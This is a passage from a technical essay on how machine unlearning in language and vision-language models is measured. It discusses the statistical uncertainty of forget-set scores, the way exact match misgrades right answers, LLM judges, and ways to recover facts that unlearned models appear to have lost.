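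Liu and colleagues included the test set to check whether forgetting carries over to new versions of the questions. Idefics2 starts with a much lower score on this set than on the original items, so its score has less room to fall. Gradient ascent lowered the test-set score from 24.97% to 21.44%, a drop of 3.53 points, compared with 14.68 points on the original items. One possible explanation is that much of what gradient ascent removed was the model's ability to answer in the form it had practised, which the altered items had already disrupted.

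### How many answers are behind a percentage?

Liu and colleagues don't say how many cloze items are in the forget set. The benchmark's totals work out at four per profile, so 25 people should have about 100. For a score $p$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.258 \times 0.742}{100}} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on these items and the score on a very large number of similar ones. A 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the original model's 25.81% is compatible with anything from about 17% to 34%.

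The figure of 100 items is inferred from the totals, but scores in later papers fit it well. *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports forget-set scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B that correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 46, 96 and 146 for the three sizes of forget set, apart from two rows that are probably errors (discussed below). These totals are each four short of 50, 100 and 150, perhaps because Chen and colleagues used two of the four items about each person and a few items dropped out.

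The original 25.81%, however, isn't a whole number of answers out of 100. In the pruning paper, Liu and colleagues reprint the same scores and explain that they are averages of the results with and without photographs. Averaging two scores out of 50 would still give a whole percentage, so perhaps the two halves had different numbers of items, or the researchers averaged several runs. The total of 100 is a working estimate until someone counts the items in the dataset.

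### Comparing the same items before and after

If the original and unlearned models had each answered a separate sample of 100 items, the standard error of the difference between 25.81% and 17.19% would be about 5.8 points. The 8.62-point drop is only about 1.5 times that, so it could easily be due to chance.

However, both models answered the same items, and a paired test can make use of this. It ignores the items on which nothing changed and counts only those that the model got right before and wrong afterwards ($b$), and those that it got wrong before and right afterwards ($c$). The standard error of the fall is then

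$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the number of matches falls from 26 to 17 out of 100. If the model lost nine matches and gained none, the standard error of the drop is 2.9 points. If it lost 20 and gained 11, the net drop is still nine, but the standard error is 5.5 points.

The test assumes that if unlearning had no systematic effect, each changed item would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine losses and no gains would then be 0.4%. For 20 losses and 11 gains, it would be 15%. The published averages are the same in both cases, so readers can't run this test unless the researchers release the answers to each item.

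With no gains, at least six losses are needed to get below the conventional 5% threshold. That is a drop of six points on a 100-item test and 12 points on a 50-item test. These are minimums, because any gain raises the number of losses needed.

The paired test still assumes that the items are independent, which they aren't. If the model doesn't recognise a person's photograph, it will probably miss every blank that depends on the photograph. Two of the four items about a person may also repeat the sentences in the other two without the picture. In the extreme case where a model always gets all four right or all four wrong, 100 items give no more information than 25 independent ones, and the standard error doubles to nearly 9 points.

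Resampling by person accounts for this. The researcher draws 25 people at random from the 25 in the forget set, allowing repeats, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw of a person includes all the items about them and both models' answers. The researcher then calculates the drop in the score, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Doing the same with the retain set gives a range for selectivity.

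Most of the uncertainty in selectivity comes from the forget set. By the same estimate, the retain set has about 1,900 items for 475 people, and the standard error of its score is only about one point. If the items were independent and the samples separate, the selectivity of gradient ascent would have a standard error of about 6 points. The values for LLaVA at 5% range from −3.41 to +0.92, which is too small a spread to rank the methods. The values are still evidence that none of the methods removed the target people cleanly, because clean removal would probably have given a selectivity of 15 or 20 points, depending on the floor.

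The evidence of damage to other knowledge is much better. Gradient ascent lowered LLaVA's score by 8.69 points on the celebrity set, which should have about 612 items. That drop is more than four times the standard error, even without a paired test.

None of these calculations accounts for randomness in the unlearning run. Training the same model again with a different random seed, or choosing a different 25 people to forget, could produce a different result. Measuring this variation would require repeating the experiment several times. Chen and colleagues report using one fixed seed for all their evaluations, which keeps the comparison between methods consistent but doesn't show how much the scores would vary.

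### Later scores on the same benchmark

Three papers report scores for using gradient ascent to make LLaVA-1.5-7B forget 5% of the people. They differ in both the model's score before unlearning and how much gradient ascent changes it.

| Paper | Forget set, before → after | Retain set, before → after | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2024) | 25.81 → 17.19 | 27.83 → 18.96 | −0.25 |
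| Ding and colleagues (2026) | 54.00 → 24.00 | 55.47 → 38.91 | +13.44 |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 23.91 → 21.74 | 18.81 → 19.00 | +2.36 |

After gradient ascent, Ding and colleagues' model correctly filled about as many forget-set blanks as the original models in the other two papers. So a score of 24% could come from a model that has lost more than half its matches or from one that hasn't undergone unlearning. The groups fine-tuned their own original models and may have used different prompts or matching rules, and gradient ascent is very sensitive to its settings. These differences make it misleading to rank scores from different papers together, but each paper's selectivity can still show whether a method affected the target people more than everyone else in that experiment.

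The pruning paper shows why this is useful. Its method, MANU, zeroes the weights of neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. On LLaVA at 5%, MANU's forget-set score was 17.08%, almost the same as gradient ascent's 17.19%. But its retain-set score was 24.08%, compared with 18.96% for gradient ascent, and its selectivity was +4.98.

The same paper shows how a lower forget-set score can be a worse result. With 10% of the people to be forgotten, Liu and colleagues pruned 2%, 5% and then 10% of their candidate neurons. The forget-set score fell slightly, from 19.44% to 18.47% to 18.10%. Meanwhile, the retain-set score fell from 24.61% to 22.61% to 18.16%, and selectivity dropped from +3.65 to +2.62 to −1.46. The heaviest pruning gave the best forget-set score, but it also removed more of what the model should have kept.

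Ding and colleagues report the largest effect. Their method, CUSE, has the model answer questions about a target person and checks which words in the answer depend on the person's face or name. It then trains the model to change those words most, guided by a copy of the original model that is instructed to withhold the information. On LLaVA, the forget-set score fell from 54.00% to 10.00% while the retain-set score rose slightly, from 55.47% to 55.89%, giving a selectivity of +44.42.

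If there were 50 items, as the even percentages suggest, the number of matches fell from 27 to 5. A net loss of 22 is too large to be plausibly due to chance, even if the two items about each person always changed together. Training on the model's own answers seems to have made a large difference, because the forget-set score only fell to 48.00% when Ding and colleagues used fixed answers instead. CUSE also did well on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a selectivity of +27.83. All the other methods in their LLaVA table are selective too, from +12.79 for KL minimisation to +31.17 for ASRU. The weak results in the original study therefore don't show that these methods can never target the right people.

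Chen and colleagues' method, VGID, has more mixed results. They replace the target person's photograph with random noise, add an instruction to refuse, and record how the original model responds. They then train a copy of the model to respond the same way to the real photograph without the instruction. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the forget-set score fell from 23.91% to 10.86% and the retain-set score rose from 18.81% to 24.00%, giving a selectivity of +18.24.

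On 46 items, that fall is a change from 11 matches to 5. If the model lost six matches and gained none, the paired test gives a probability of 3%. If it lost seven and gained one, the probability is 7%. So the result is borderline at best, and the test doesn't account for several items being about the same person.

More than a quarter of the selectivity also comes from the rise on the retain set, which isn't forgetting. That rise may not be real. Chen and colleagues write that all methods used the same data splits, but the retain-set scores for VGID and its variants with different kinds of noise are mostly multiples of half a point, as they would be with 200 items. The original model's score of 18.81% is impossible with 200 items. If the two scores come from different samples, some of the difference is probably chance, since a score of 24% on 200 items has a standard error of 3 points.

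On the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VGID did the opposite of what it should. It left the forget-set score at 10.42% (5 out of 48) but lowered the retain-set score from 16.16% to 1.01%, for a selectivity of −15.15. Someone looking only at the forget-set score would conclude that the method had no effect.

Goh and colleagues' results also varied between models. With photographs, their method, SIEVE, had a selectivity of +10.99 on LLaVA but −3.53 on Qwen2-VL-7B. Without photographs, its selectivity was about +12 on both. Gradient difference had a selectivity of −9.59 on LLaVA with photographs, because it lowered the model's score by 7.40 points on the forget set and 16.99 points on the retain set.

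Some published rows need checking before anyone reuses them. Chen and colleagues also tested RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representation of the forget-set examples. All nine of its scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B at 10% are identical to its scores for Qwen2.5-VL-3B at 15%, presumably because of a copying error. The forget-set cloze score in both rows is 11.49%, or 17 out of 148. LLaVA's other forget-set cloze scores at 10% fit 96 items, and no whole number of answers out of 96 gives 11.49%. RMU's forget-set cloze score for LLaVA at 15% is 14.58%, which fits 14 out of 96 but no whole number out of 146, so that row may hold the 10% results.

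## How often does exact match mark a right answer wrong?

Exact match can reject from about a fifth to more than four-fifths of a model's right answers, depending mostly on how the model phrases them. Most of these rates come from studies of ordinary question answering that compared exact-match scores with human grades. The rates matter here because unlearning can change how a model phrases its answers, and exact match then rejects a different share of right answers than it did before.

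### Right answers that fail

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score their unlearning benchmark with a language model instead of exact match, and they give two examples to explain why. In the first, the question is which sport Hope Solo played as a goalkeeper. The reference answer is "association football", so a model that answers "soccer" would score 0 under exact match.

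The second question is who is held in Azkaban, the prison in the Harry Potter books. The reference answer is "magical criminals", and the model's answer is "Wizards and witches who have committed crimes". This scores 0 on exact match. Qian and colleagues report a ROUGE-L of 0.12, but that should also be 0 because the two phrases have no word in common. The 0.12 may belong to a longer version of the answer. If the two questions were in a forget set, the model's answers to both would count as forgotten.

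Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, studied such failures systematically. They took 301 questions from Natural Questions-Open, a standard set of factual questions, and collected answers from 12 systems. Two people graded every answer, and a third settled their disagreements. The graders accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected, for these reasons:

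| Why the answer failed | Share of the 493 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 50.3% | "1995" against "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" |
| One of several true answers | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as a government monopoly |
| More or less precise | 15.0% | "1960" against "July 4, 1960" |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | "K'iche" stored as Mexico's largest ethnic group |

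Cloze item writers can prevent many of the failures in the second and fourth rows. PPU-Bench's writing rules, for example, ban lists and require a unique answer. The failures in the other two rows, about two-thirds of the total, are harder to prevent because they come from how the model words its answer.

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) adds some cases that look even more trivial. Exact match marks "0.5–1.4 m" wrong when the reference answer is "50–140 cm", and "Napoleon" wrong when it is "Napoleon's". Raters judged 55% of the paper's non-matching pairs of SQuAD answers to be equivalent, so an answer from these systems that scored 0 was about as likely to be right as wrong.

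### How many right answers are lost?

The 55% is a share of the rejected answers. The share of right answers that exact match rejects is more useful for unlearning, and it follows from Kamalloo and colleagues' scores.

| System | Exact match | Human grades | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% |
| InstructGPT with 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
| InstructGPT without examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |

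DPR copies its answer from a Wikipedia passage, which keeps it short and close to the reference answer. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, writes its own. The last two rows both show InstructGPT and differ only in that one prompt included 64 sample questions with answers. Those samples raised its human-graded accuracy by 4.4 points but its exact-match score by 21.3 points, presumably because they showed the model what a short answer looks like. The version with samples ranked 11th of the 12 systems by exact match and first by human grading.

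The gap also depends on the questions. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared human grades with a word-matching score for five systems. On Natural Questions, the human grades were 5 to 20 points higher. On TriviaQA, they were at most 5 points higher, and for one system the two scores were identical. TriviaQA lists alternative names for its answers, which may explain part of the difference.

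Exact match can reject right answers much more often when the answers are technical. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that at least one of the tested models reproduced the reference exactly in only about 20% of the answer slots. The best model got 66.0% right, so exact match would have rejected more than two-thirds of its right answers even if it had produced all of the exact matches.

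Exact match should reject far fewer right answers when the blank takes one word, such as "American". The original model in an unlearning experiment has also usually just been fine-tuned on the profiles, so its right answers are more likely to use their wording. I therefore expect exact match to reject few right answers before unlearning.

 That leaves it plenty of room to rise afterwards.

### When unlearning changes the phrasing

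When exact match rejects a right answer, the error counts as forgetting on the forget set and as damage on the retain set. Applying the same rule before and after unlearning cancels these errors only if the model phrases its answers the same way both times.

In the earlier formula for the expected score, let $m = f \cdot s$, the share of recalled facts that produce a match. Without lucky guesses, the score is $k \cdot m$, where $k$ is the share of facts recalled, and the unlearned model's score relative to the original's is

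$$\frac{k_u}{k_0} \times \frac{m_u}{m_0}$$

If $m$ doesn't change, the second fraction is 1 and the ratio correctly measures how much the model has forgotten, although the fall in points is still too small because the original score was too low. But $m$ can change a lot. For InstructGPT, it was 0.45 with the sample answers and 0.18 without them. An unlearning method that had the same effect on phrasing would cut the score by about 60% without removing any facts.

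Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, found an extreme case. They invented 40 people and wrote seven questions about each in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. They trained Qwen2-7B on all of these until its exact-match score was close to 1, then applied gradient difference using only the English questions. When they asked the unlearned model a question in English, it answered in Chinese. The table shows its scores on the English questions, both by exact match and by ChatGPT's judgment of whether each answer contained the same information as the reference.

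| Scoring rule | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 0.43 | 0.90 |

By exact match, the method appears to have erased everything the model had learned about these people. By the judge's scores, it appears to have kept 90% of what it should have kept, but also 43% of what it should have lost. Scores on both sets started near 1, so selectivity (the fall on the forget set minus the fall on the retain set) is 0 by exact match and about 47 points by the judge.

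The 0.43 is imprecise because it probably represents only six of 14 answers. All the forget-set scores that Hwang and colleagues report for this experiment are consistent with a total of 14 questions, which would cover two people. But chance can't explain why a model that still knows most of the facts would score zero on both sets.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the model switched to Chinese because gradient difference makes the English answer less likely, and Chinese words with the same meaning satisfy that objective. Their other experiments fit this explanation. Llama 2, which learned mostly from English text, hardly switched languages, and its forget-set scores were similar under both rules (0.36 and 0.43). Llama 3.1, which has stronger Spanish, switched to Spanish. When the researchers unlearned the facts in all the languages at once, the switching almost disappeared.

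It also didn't happen when Qwen2 had learned the profiles only in English, so it is unlikely to explain scores on an English-only benchmark. A shift from short phrases to full sentences is more plausible there, and it could mislead in the same way. In the original MLLMU-Bench results, gradient ascent lowered LLaVA's score by about a third on both the forget set and the retain set. Real damage to the model's knowledge would produce that pattern, but so would a change in phrasing that removed a third of the matches on both sets. Some of the printed answers are plainly wrong, which points to real damage, but the averages can't show how much of the drop is due to that damage.

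*Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same group, handles the language problem by translating every answer into English before a judge compares it with the reference. The researchers also measure what share of the facts that seem forgotten in one language the model still gives in another. If a model misses ten facts in English but gives four of them in Albanian, that pair of languages scores 0.4. The method depends on good translation, which is less certain for Tamil than for Spanish.

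### Wrong answers that pass

Exact match seldom accepts a wrong answer, but it can when the reference itself is wrong, as with "K'iche". A model that repeats the mistake then scores 1. Containment match accepts many more wrong answers. For Lena Forsberg's residence, it accepts both "She has never lived in Oslo, Norway" and "Bergen, Norway, or Oslo, Norway, or Stockholm, Sweden", because both contain the reference answer.

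An automatic grader can also mark an answer correct by accident. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of how models retrieve information from long chat histories, describes five answers to the same question in which the model said it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to include the reference answer. The grader marked these answers correct.

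An LLM judge (a language model that decides whether an answer is right) can make the same mistake if its instructions encourage it. Qian and colleagues tell their judge to accept any response that contains the reference, so a denial that repeats the fact would pass. They also tell it to reject any response that is only a number, which could mark a correct birth year wrong.

Accepting wrong answers on a forget set makes a model seem to remember more than it does, and accepting them on a retain set hides damage from unlearning. The list of three cities is harder to judge. A stranger could learn something from it about where Forsberg lives, but much less than from a plain "Oslo, Norway", so such answers are worth counting separately.

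### Alias lists and partial credit

The simplest fix is to store more than one reference answer. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, looked up each answer in Freebase, a large database of facts, and added all its listed aliases. "Tim Cook" then counted as correct for a question whose only stored answer had been "Timothy Donald Cook". The added aliases raised exact match scores by 1.5 points on Natural Questions, 0.7 on SQuAD and about 2.4 on TriviaQA. The Wikipedia aliases that come with TriviaQA raised the score there by 4.8 points.

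Si and colleagues checked 150 answers that the aliases had changed from wrong to right, 50 from each of three datasets, and judged 145 of them correct. They found more errors when they used the aliases to find training passages. In one, the database gave "France" as an alias of "Paris", which is wrong when the question asks for a city. In another, the question asked for Everton football club's nickname, and the alias was the club's ordinary name.

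The larger problem is that an alias list covers few of the ways to word a right answer. On Natural Questions, adding aliases raised one system's score by 1.5 points, whereas human grading raised the score of a similar system, DPR, by 12.9 points. Databases list names of people, places and organisations, but not every way to say "environmental scientist". An alias list also doesn't help when the model answers in a full sentence instead of a phrase.

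Researchers can also build the list of accepted answers from the models' own responses. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about early literacy, reports that during development many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the expected answers. In an unlearning study, researchers could read the original model's answers that were marked wrong and add the valid ones to the list before unlearning begins. A correct answer phrased in a new way after unlearning would still be marked wrong.

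Scores such as F1 and ROUGE-L give partial credit for shared words, which helps when an answer has extra or missing words but not when it uses synonyms. An answer can also score high because it shares words with the reference, even if it means something else. In a computer science example from Bulian and colleagues, the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the model answers "P is not equal to NP", which is a different claim but has an F1 of 0.84.

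In *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured how well ROUGE-L tracks human scores for systems that look up documents before they answer. The correlation was 0.357 on questions with definite answers and 0.209 on open-ended ones (1 would be perfect). The human scores covered conciseness and support from the documents as well as correctness, so ROUGE-L might correlate better with human scores for correctness alone.

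### LLM judges

A language model used as a judge can recognise that "soccer" and "association football" are the same sport, which none of the matching rules can do without a list of synonyms. Early judges were not very reliable, though. In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues found that GPT-4 rejected 137 of the 493 right answers that exact match had missed. InstructGPT also erred the other way, accepting at least 30 of the 86 long answers that human graders had marked wrong, apparently because those answers contained plausible but invented details.

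Newer models grade answers much better when they can see the reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, used Scott's π to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On mathematics problems, where software can check the answers, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. Qwen3 with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference. On two sets of harder questions in ordinary language, the better model judges agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. When frontier models graded without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers that they accepted.

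These results apply to questions with one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their original questions because those questions were too vague or had several answers. Cloze items that follow strict writing rules should have only one correct answer.

Work from 2026 reports similarly high agreement:

- *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of finding small details in images, uses exact match first and only asks a judge about the answers that fail. People checked 1,800 of the resulting grades, from six model runs, and agreed with more than 95% in every run.
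- *SanSi* (2026) has a judge sort answers into correct, partial, hedged (several candidates, one of them right) and wrong. The judge marked all 9,144 exact matches correct. When the researchers reworded its instructions and regraded 500 answers, 97.4% got the same label. These checks show that the judge is consistent, but not that people would agree with it.

The hedged label would work well for a forget set because it separates the list of three cities from a confident answer. The partial label would likewise separate "Oslo" without "Norway" from a complete answer.

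On a forget set of 100 blanks, 95% agreement leaves up to five disputed answers, which could change the score by up to five points. For comparison, gradient ascent lowered LLaVA's forget-set score by about nine points. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. People don't agree perfectly either. In the LongMemEval study, the human graders agreed on 92.7% of the answers that both had definitely marked right or wrong. A forget set of this size is small enough for a person to read every answer.

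Judges cost more than string matching, but the cost is usually modest. Chandak and colleagues found that generating and judging free answers was generally no more expensive than running a multiple-choice test, because models wrote longer responses when they could see the options. Changes to the judge are a bigger worry, since companies update and retire the models they offer online. If researchers grade the original model with one version of a judge and the unlearned model with another, some of the difference in scores may come from the judge. They can avoid this by downloading an open model to use as the judge, turning off random sampling and regrading all the answers together.

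A judge's instructions matter as much as the choice of model. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* takes a majority vote of three judges from different companies, but tells them to accept only differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing, so they would reject "soccer" just as exact match does. Chandak and colleagues warn that they didn't test whether a judge would wrongly accept vague answers or several answers at once. An unlearned model may well produce such answers, so researchers should test their judge on some before they trust its scores.

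### When the string is the fact

Exact match is the right rule for facts such as phone numbers, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong and partial credit makes little sense. The code still has to convert numbers to one standard format before comparing them. "020 7946 0958" and "+44 20 7946 0958" are the same London number, but they remain different strings after the code removes spaces and punctuation. Exact match is also right for passwords, account numbers and other identifiers, though in passwords capital letters matter too.

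Software libraries sometimes replace an old function with a new one and mark the old one as deprecated, which means that programmers should stop using it. Models trained on old code keep suggesting the deprecated function. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to stop three code-writing models from doing this. One of the deprecated functions was `torch.norm`, which `torch.linalg.norm` replaces.

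They gave each model the beginning of a piece of real code, sampled five continuations, and kept the example only if at least one contained the old name. After unlearning, they sampled five more and counted how many contained the old name. They call this measure "API Exact Match", but it checks only whether the output contains the name, which suits the task because the name sits inside a longer line of code. Three of the eight methods they tested, including gradient ascent, brought the average share of continuations with the old name below 6% on all three models. These methods also made the models generate the new names less often.

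A grader that compares meaning could be less accurate than a string search for this task. `torch.linalg.norm` does much the same job as `torch.norm`, so the grader might treat them as equivalent and mark the model as still remembering the old function, even though switching to the new name is a success. Liu, He and colleagues don't require the new name, since a programmer can often solve the same problem with a different function.

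Even so, a plain text search can miss the old function or mistake another function for it. A program can import `norm` from `torch` and then call it as `norm(x)`, so `torch.norm` never appears in the code. A search for `torch.svd`, another deprecated function, also matches `torch.svd_lowrank`, a different function. Code that reads the program's import lines and compares complete function names avoids both errors.

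## Does a failed blank mean that the fact is gone?

A model may still hold a fact after failing the blank, even if the scoring rule never makes a mistake. The failure shows only that the model didn't give the fact in reply to one sentence, usually on one attempt. It may still give the fact if researchers change the format, ask a question that depends on the fact, draw several answers, or change the weights slightly. Researchers have tried all of these on unlearned models, and most of the unlearning methods they tested left many facts recoverable.

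It is harder to say how many of the facts behind failed blanks remain in the model. A recovered answer is evidence that a fact survived unlearning only if a model trained only on the retained data recovers it less often, and most of these experiments lack that comparison.

### The same fact in another format

Unlearning methods usually train on one format, such as questions and answers, and the forgetting may not carry over to others. Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs about each. They started from versions of Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 that had learned all the pairs, applied three unlearning methods to the 200 pairs about ten of the authors, and then tested the same facts in five other formats:

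- Cloze items give the question and the beginning of the answer, with the end missing.
- Multiple-choice items offer two, three or four answers.
- Analogy items pair some authors with facts about them and ask for the matching fact about another author.
- Odd-one-out items mix one statement from the forget set with several from the retain set, or the reverse, and ask which doesn't belong.
- Comprehension items supply a passage that contains the facts, so they mainly test reading.

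Joshi and colleagues didn't score the cloze items by exact match. They used the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer, adjusted for length:

$$\text{cloze score} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the reference answer, and $P(x_i)$ is each token's probability given the text before it. Llama-2's average score was only 0.018 before any unlearning, so Joshi and colleagues multiplied the cloze scores by ten to make them visible in a plot. For a three-token answer, a score of 0.018 means the whole answer has a probability of about six in a million. The model would fail exact match on such an item, although it scored 0.93 on ROUGE when it answered questions about the same authors.

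The next table shows Llama-2's forget-set scores before and after 24 steps of gradient difference. The first column of numbers is for a model that was never trained on any of the authors.

| Format | Never trained | Before unlearning | After 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (ROUGE) | 0.403 | 0.926 | 0.402 |
| Cloze (probability) | 0.0032 | 0.0181 | 0.0154 |
| Multiple choice, four options | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.595 |
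| Multiple choice, two options | 0.720 | 0.810 | 0.755 |
| Analogy | 0.370 | 0.405 | 0.370 |
| Odd one out | 0.225 | 0.210 | 0.225 |

The model's score on the questions was back at the never-trained level, as if it had forgotten everything, but its cloze score had fallen by only 18% of the possible amount. Phi-1.5 showed a similar gap after 18 steps, when its score had fallen by 97% of the possible amount on questions and 44% on cloze items.

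On the retain set, Llama-2's question score also dropped, from 0.94 to 0.42, while its cloze score rose slightly. Gradient difference therefore seems to have damaged the model's ability to answer questions about any of the authors much more than its stored facts about them. After six more steps, the forget-set cloze score was close to that of a model never trained on these authors, but the question score was 0.13, far below that model's. Some of the unlearned model's printed answers are the word "love" repeated dozens of times.

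The other formats were less informative. The model never trained on the authors' biographies chose the right answer out of four 59% of the time, so many of the wrong options must have been easy to spot. Learning the biographies raised that by only six points, or 12 questions out of 200, which left little for unlearning to remove. The model scored slightly below the 25% expected by chance on the odd-one-out items throughout.

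In these averages, the blanks revealed knowledge that the questions missed, but on individual facts either format could succeed where the other failed. When Joshi and colleagues asked the unlearned Llama-2 where the author Hina Ameen was born, it correctly answered Karachi, and it also picked Karachi from four options. But it filled in the blank with "the historical city of Lah", apparently the start of "Lahore", so a cloze test alone would have counted her birthplace as forgotten. For the universities she attended, the model filled in the blank correctly with "the University of Cambridge" but answered the ordinary question by repeating the word "love".

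### The same question in other words

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearned models on reworded versions of the questions they had been trained to forget. Its benchmark, UGBench, compares 13 methods and includes a retain-only model. These are some of the scores for Llama-2-7B after unlearning ten TOFU authors, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Probability" is the same length-adjusted measure that Joshi and colleagues used.

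| Model | ROUGE, original wording | ROUGE, reworded | Probability, original wording | Probability, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 39.6 | 35.8 | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 96.8 | 50.6 | 80.7 | 53.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 73.2 | 46.0 | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 71.0 | 47.3 | 84.4 | 61.5 |
| DPO with retain-set training | 36.6 | 27.8 | 87.1 | 65.4 |

The unlearning method "Who's Harry Potter", named after its first target, lowers the probability of whatever an overtrained copy of the model favours. Here it left almost all the answers intact, with a ROUGE of 96.8 on the original questions, but rewording the questions cut the score to 50.6. A model that has forgotten almost nothing can therefore lose nearly half its score because the questions look different, much as Idefics2 did on altered items before any unlearning. The useful comparison is between the unlearned model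 and the retain-only model on the same paraphrases, since a lower score on a paraphrase isn't a sign of forgetting.

On that comparison, gradient ascent and NPO were still about 10 points too high. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail to generalise to new wording. Their figures also support the simpler explanation that most of these methods hadn't removed the answers to the original questions either. With gradient ascent, the gap to the retain-only model was 34 ROUGE points on the original wording and 10 on the paraphrases.

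The last row matters more for exact match. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer replies such as "I do not know the answer", and this version added ordinary training on the retain set. The resulting model's ROUGE on the original questions was slightly below the retain-only model's, so anyone who scored only the generated text would think it had forgotten the authors. But its probability for the correct answer was 87.1, compared with 14.6 for the retain-only model.

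A model can refuse nearly every time and still give the correct answer a high length-adjusted probability. Suppose a correct answer has 20 tokens. The model nearly always begins with a refusal, so the first token of the correct answer has a probability of only 5%. After that token, the model gives each of the other 19 a probability close to 1. The length-adjusted probability is then $0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$. In this example, the training has changed how the model starts its answer, but the model still continues correctly once it is given the first token.

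To make a model unlearn private information, Zenglin Shi's team at Hefei University of Technology replaces the private answers in the training data with replies like "I don't know". In an interview reported in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), Shi said that a model that answers this way may only have learned to refuse. The team therefore also tried to coax the private information out of the model, and found that accurate details had become harder to get.

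### Questions that depend on the fact

A model can also use a fact without stating it. Qian and colleagues give the example of Louis Joseph, a citizen of France. Someone could ask on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. A model that answers "Europe" may have inferred this from his French citizenship, the fact it was supposed to forget.

They built questions of six such kinds and calculated a forget quality for each:

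$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

The table gives the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B and four methods. A value of 100% means the model no longer gets any of the questions right. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

| Type of question | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | RMU |
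|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 | 22.0 |
| Chain of facts | 82.8 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 33.0 |
| General rule applied to one case | 76.7 | 63.0 | 52.7 | 6.8 |
| Another name for the same thing | 69.1 | 59.9 | 39.8 | 81.6 |
| Several conditions that must all hold | 74.7 | 44.3 | 69.4 | 87.9 |
| Elimination of the alternatives | 33.3 | 31.4 | 34.9 | 81.3 |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 88.6 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 10.6 |

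Earlier benchmarks with multi-step questions mostly used chains of facts. The task vector method scored 63.5 on chain questions but only 27.6 on questions that reason back from a false consequence. No question type was hardest for every method. RMU did well on elimination questions, where the other three methods did badly, but poorly on direct questions. Another method shifts the model's attention away from key words. With that method, accuracy on the rule questions rose by more than half, giving a forget quality of −54.8.

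These percentages probably understate the forgetting on some types of question. A model can guess a person's continent because there are few continents and a French name is a strong hint. If the original model got 80% of the continent questions right, and a model that had never heard of these people could guess 40%, then complete forgetting would give a forget quality of only 50. Elimination questions could have the same weakness, because a model can find the answer by reading carefully if the question names the candidates and rules out all but one. Comparison with a retain-only model would show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing and reading, but forget quality compares the unlearned model only with the original.

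A model may also work out a forgotten fact from other facts that it was allowed to keep. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that related knowledge, even knowledge the model is unsure of, can substantially weaken unlearning when the target fact appears to be gone. This inference is acceptable if the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, because a model trained only on the retained data could make it too. But if the developer wants to keep strangers from learning where Lena Forsberg was born, the inference is a failure, and some of the supporting facts would have to be removed as well.

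### The answers that greedy decoding leaves out

With greedy decoding, exact match checks only one answer, so the model's other likely answers don't affect the score. Suppose that, when sampled, an unlearned model completes "Lena Forsberg lives in [Blank]" with "Stockholm, Sweden" 35% of the time, a refusal 25%, the correct "Oslo, Norway" 20%, and other places the rest. If these answers start with different tokens, greedy decoding always gives "Stockholm, Sweden", and the item scores 0.

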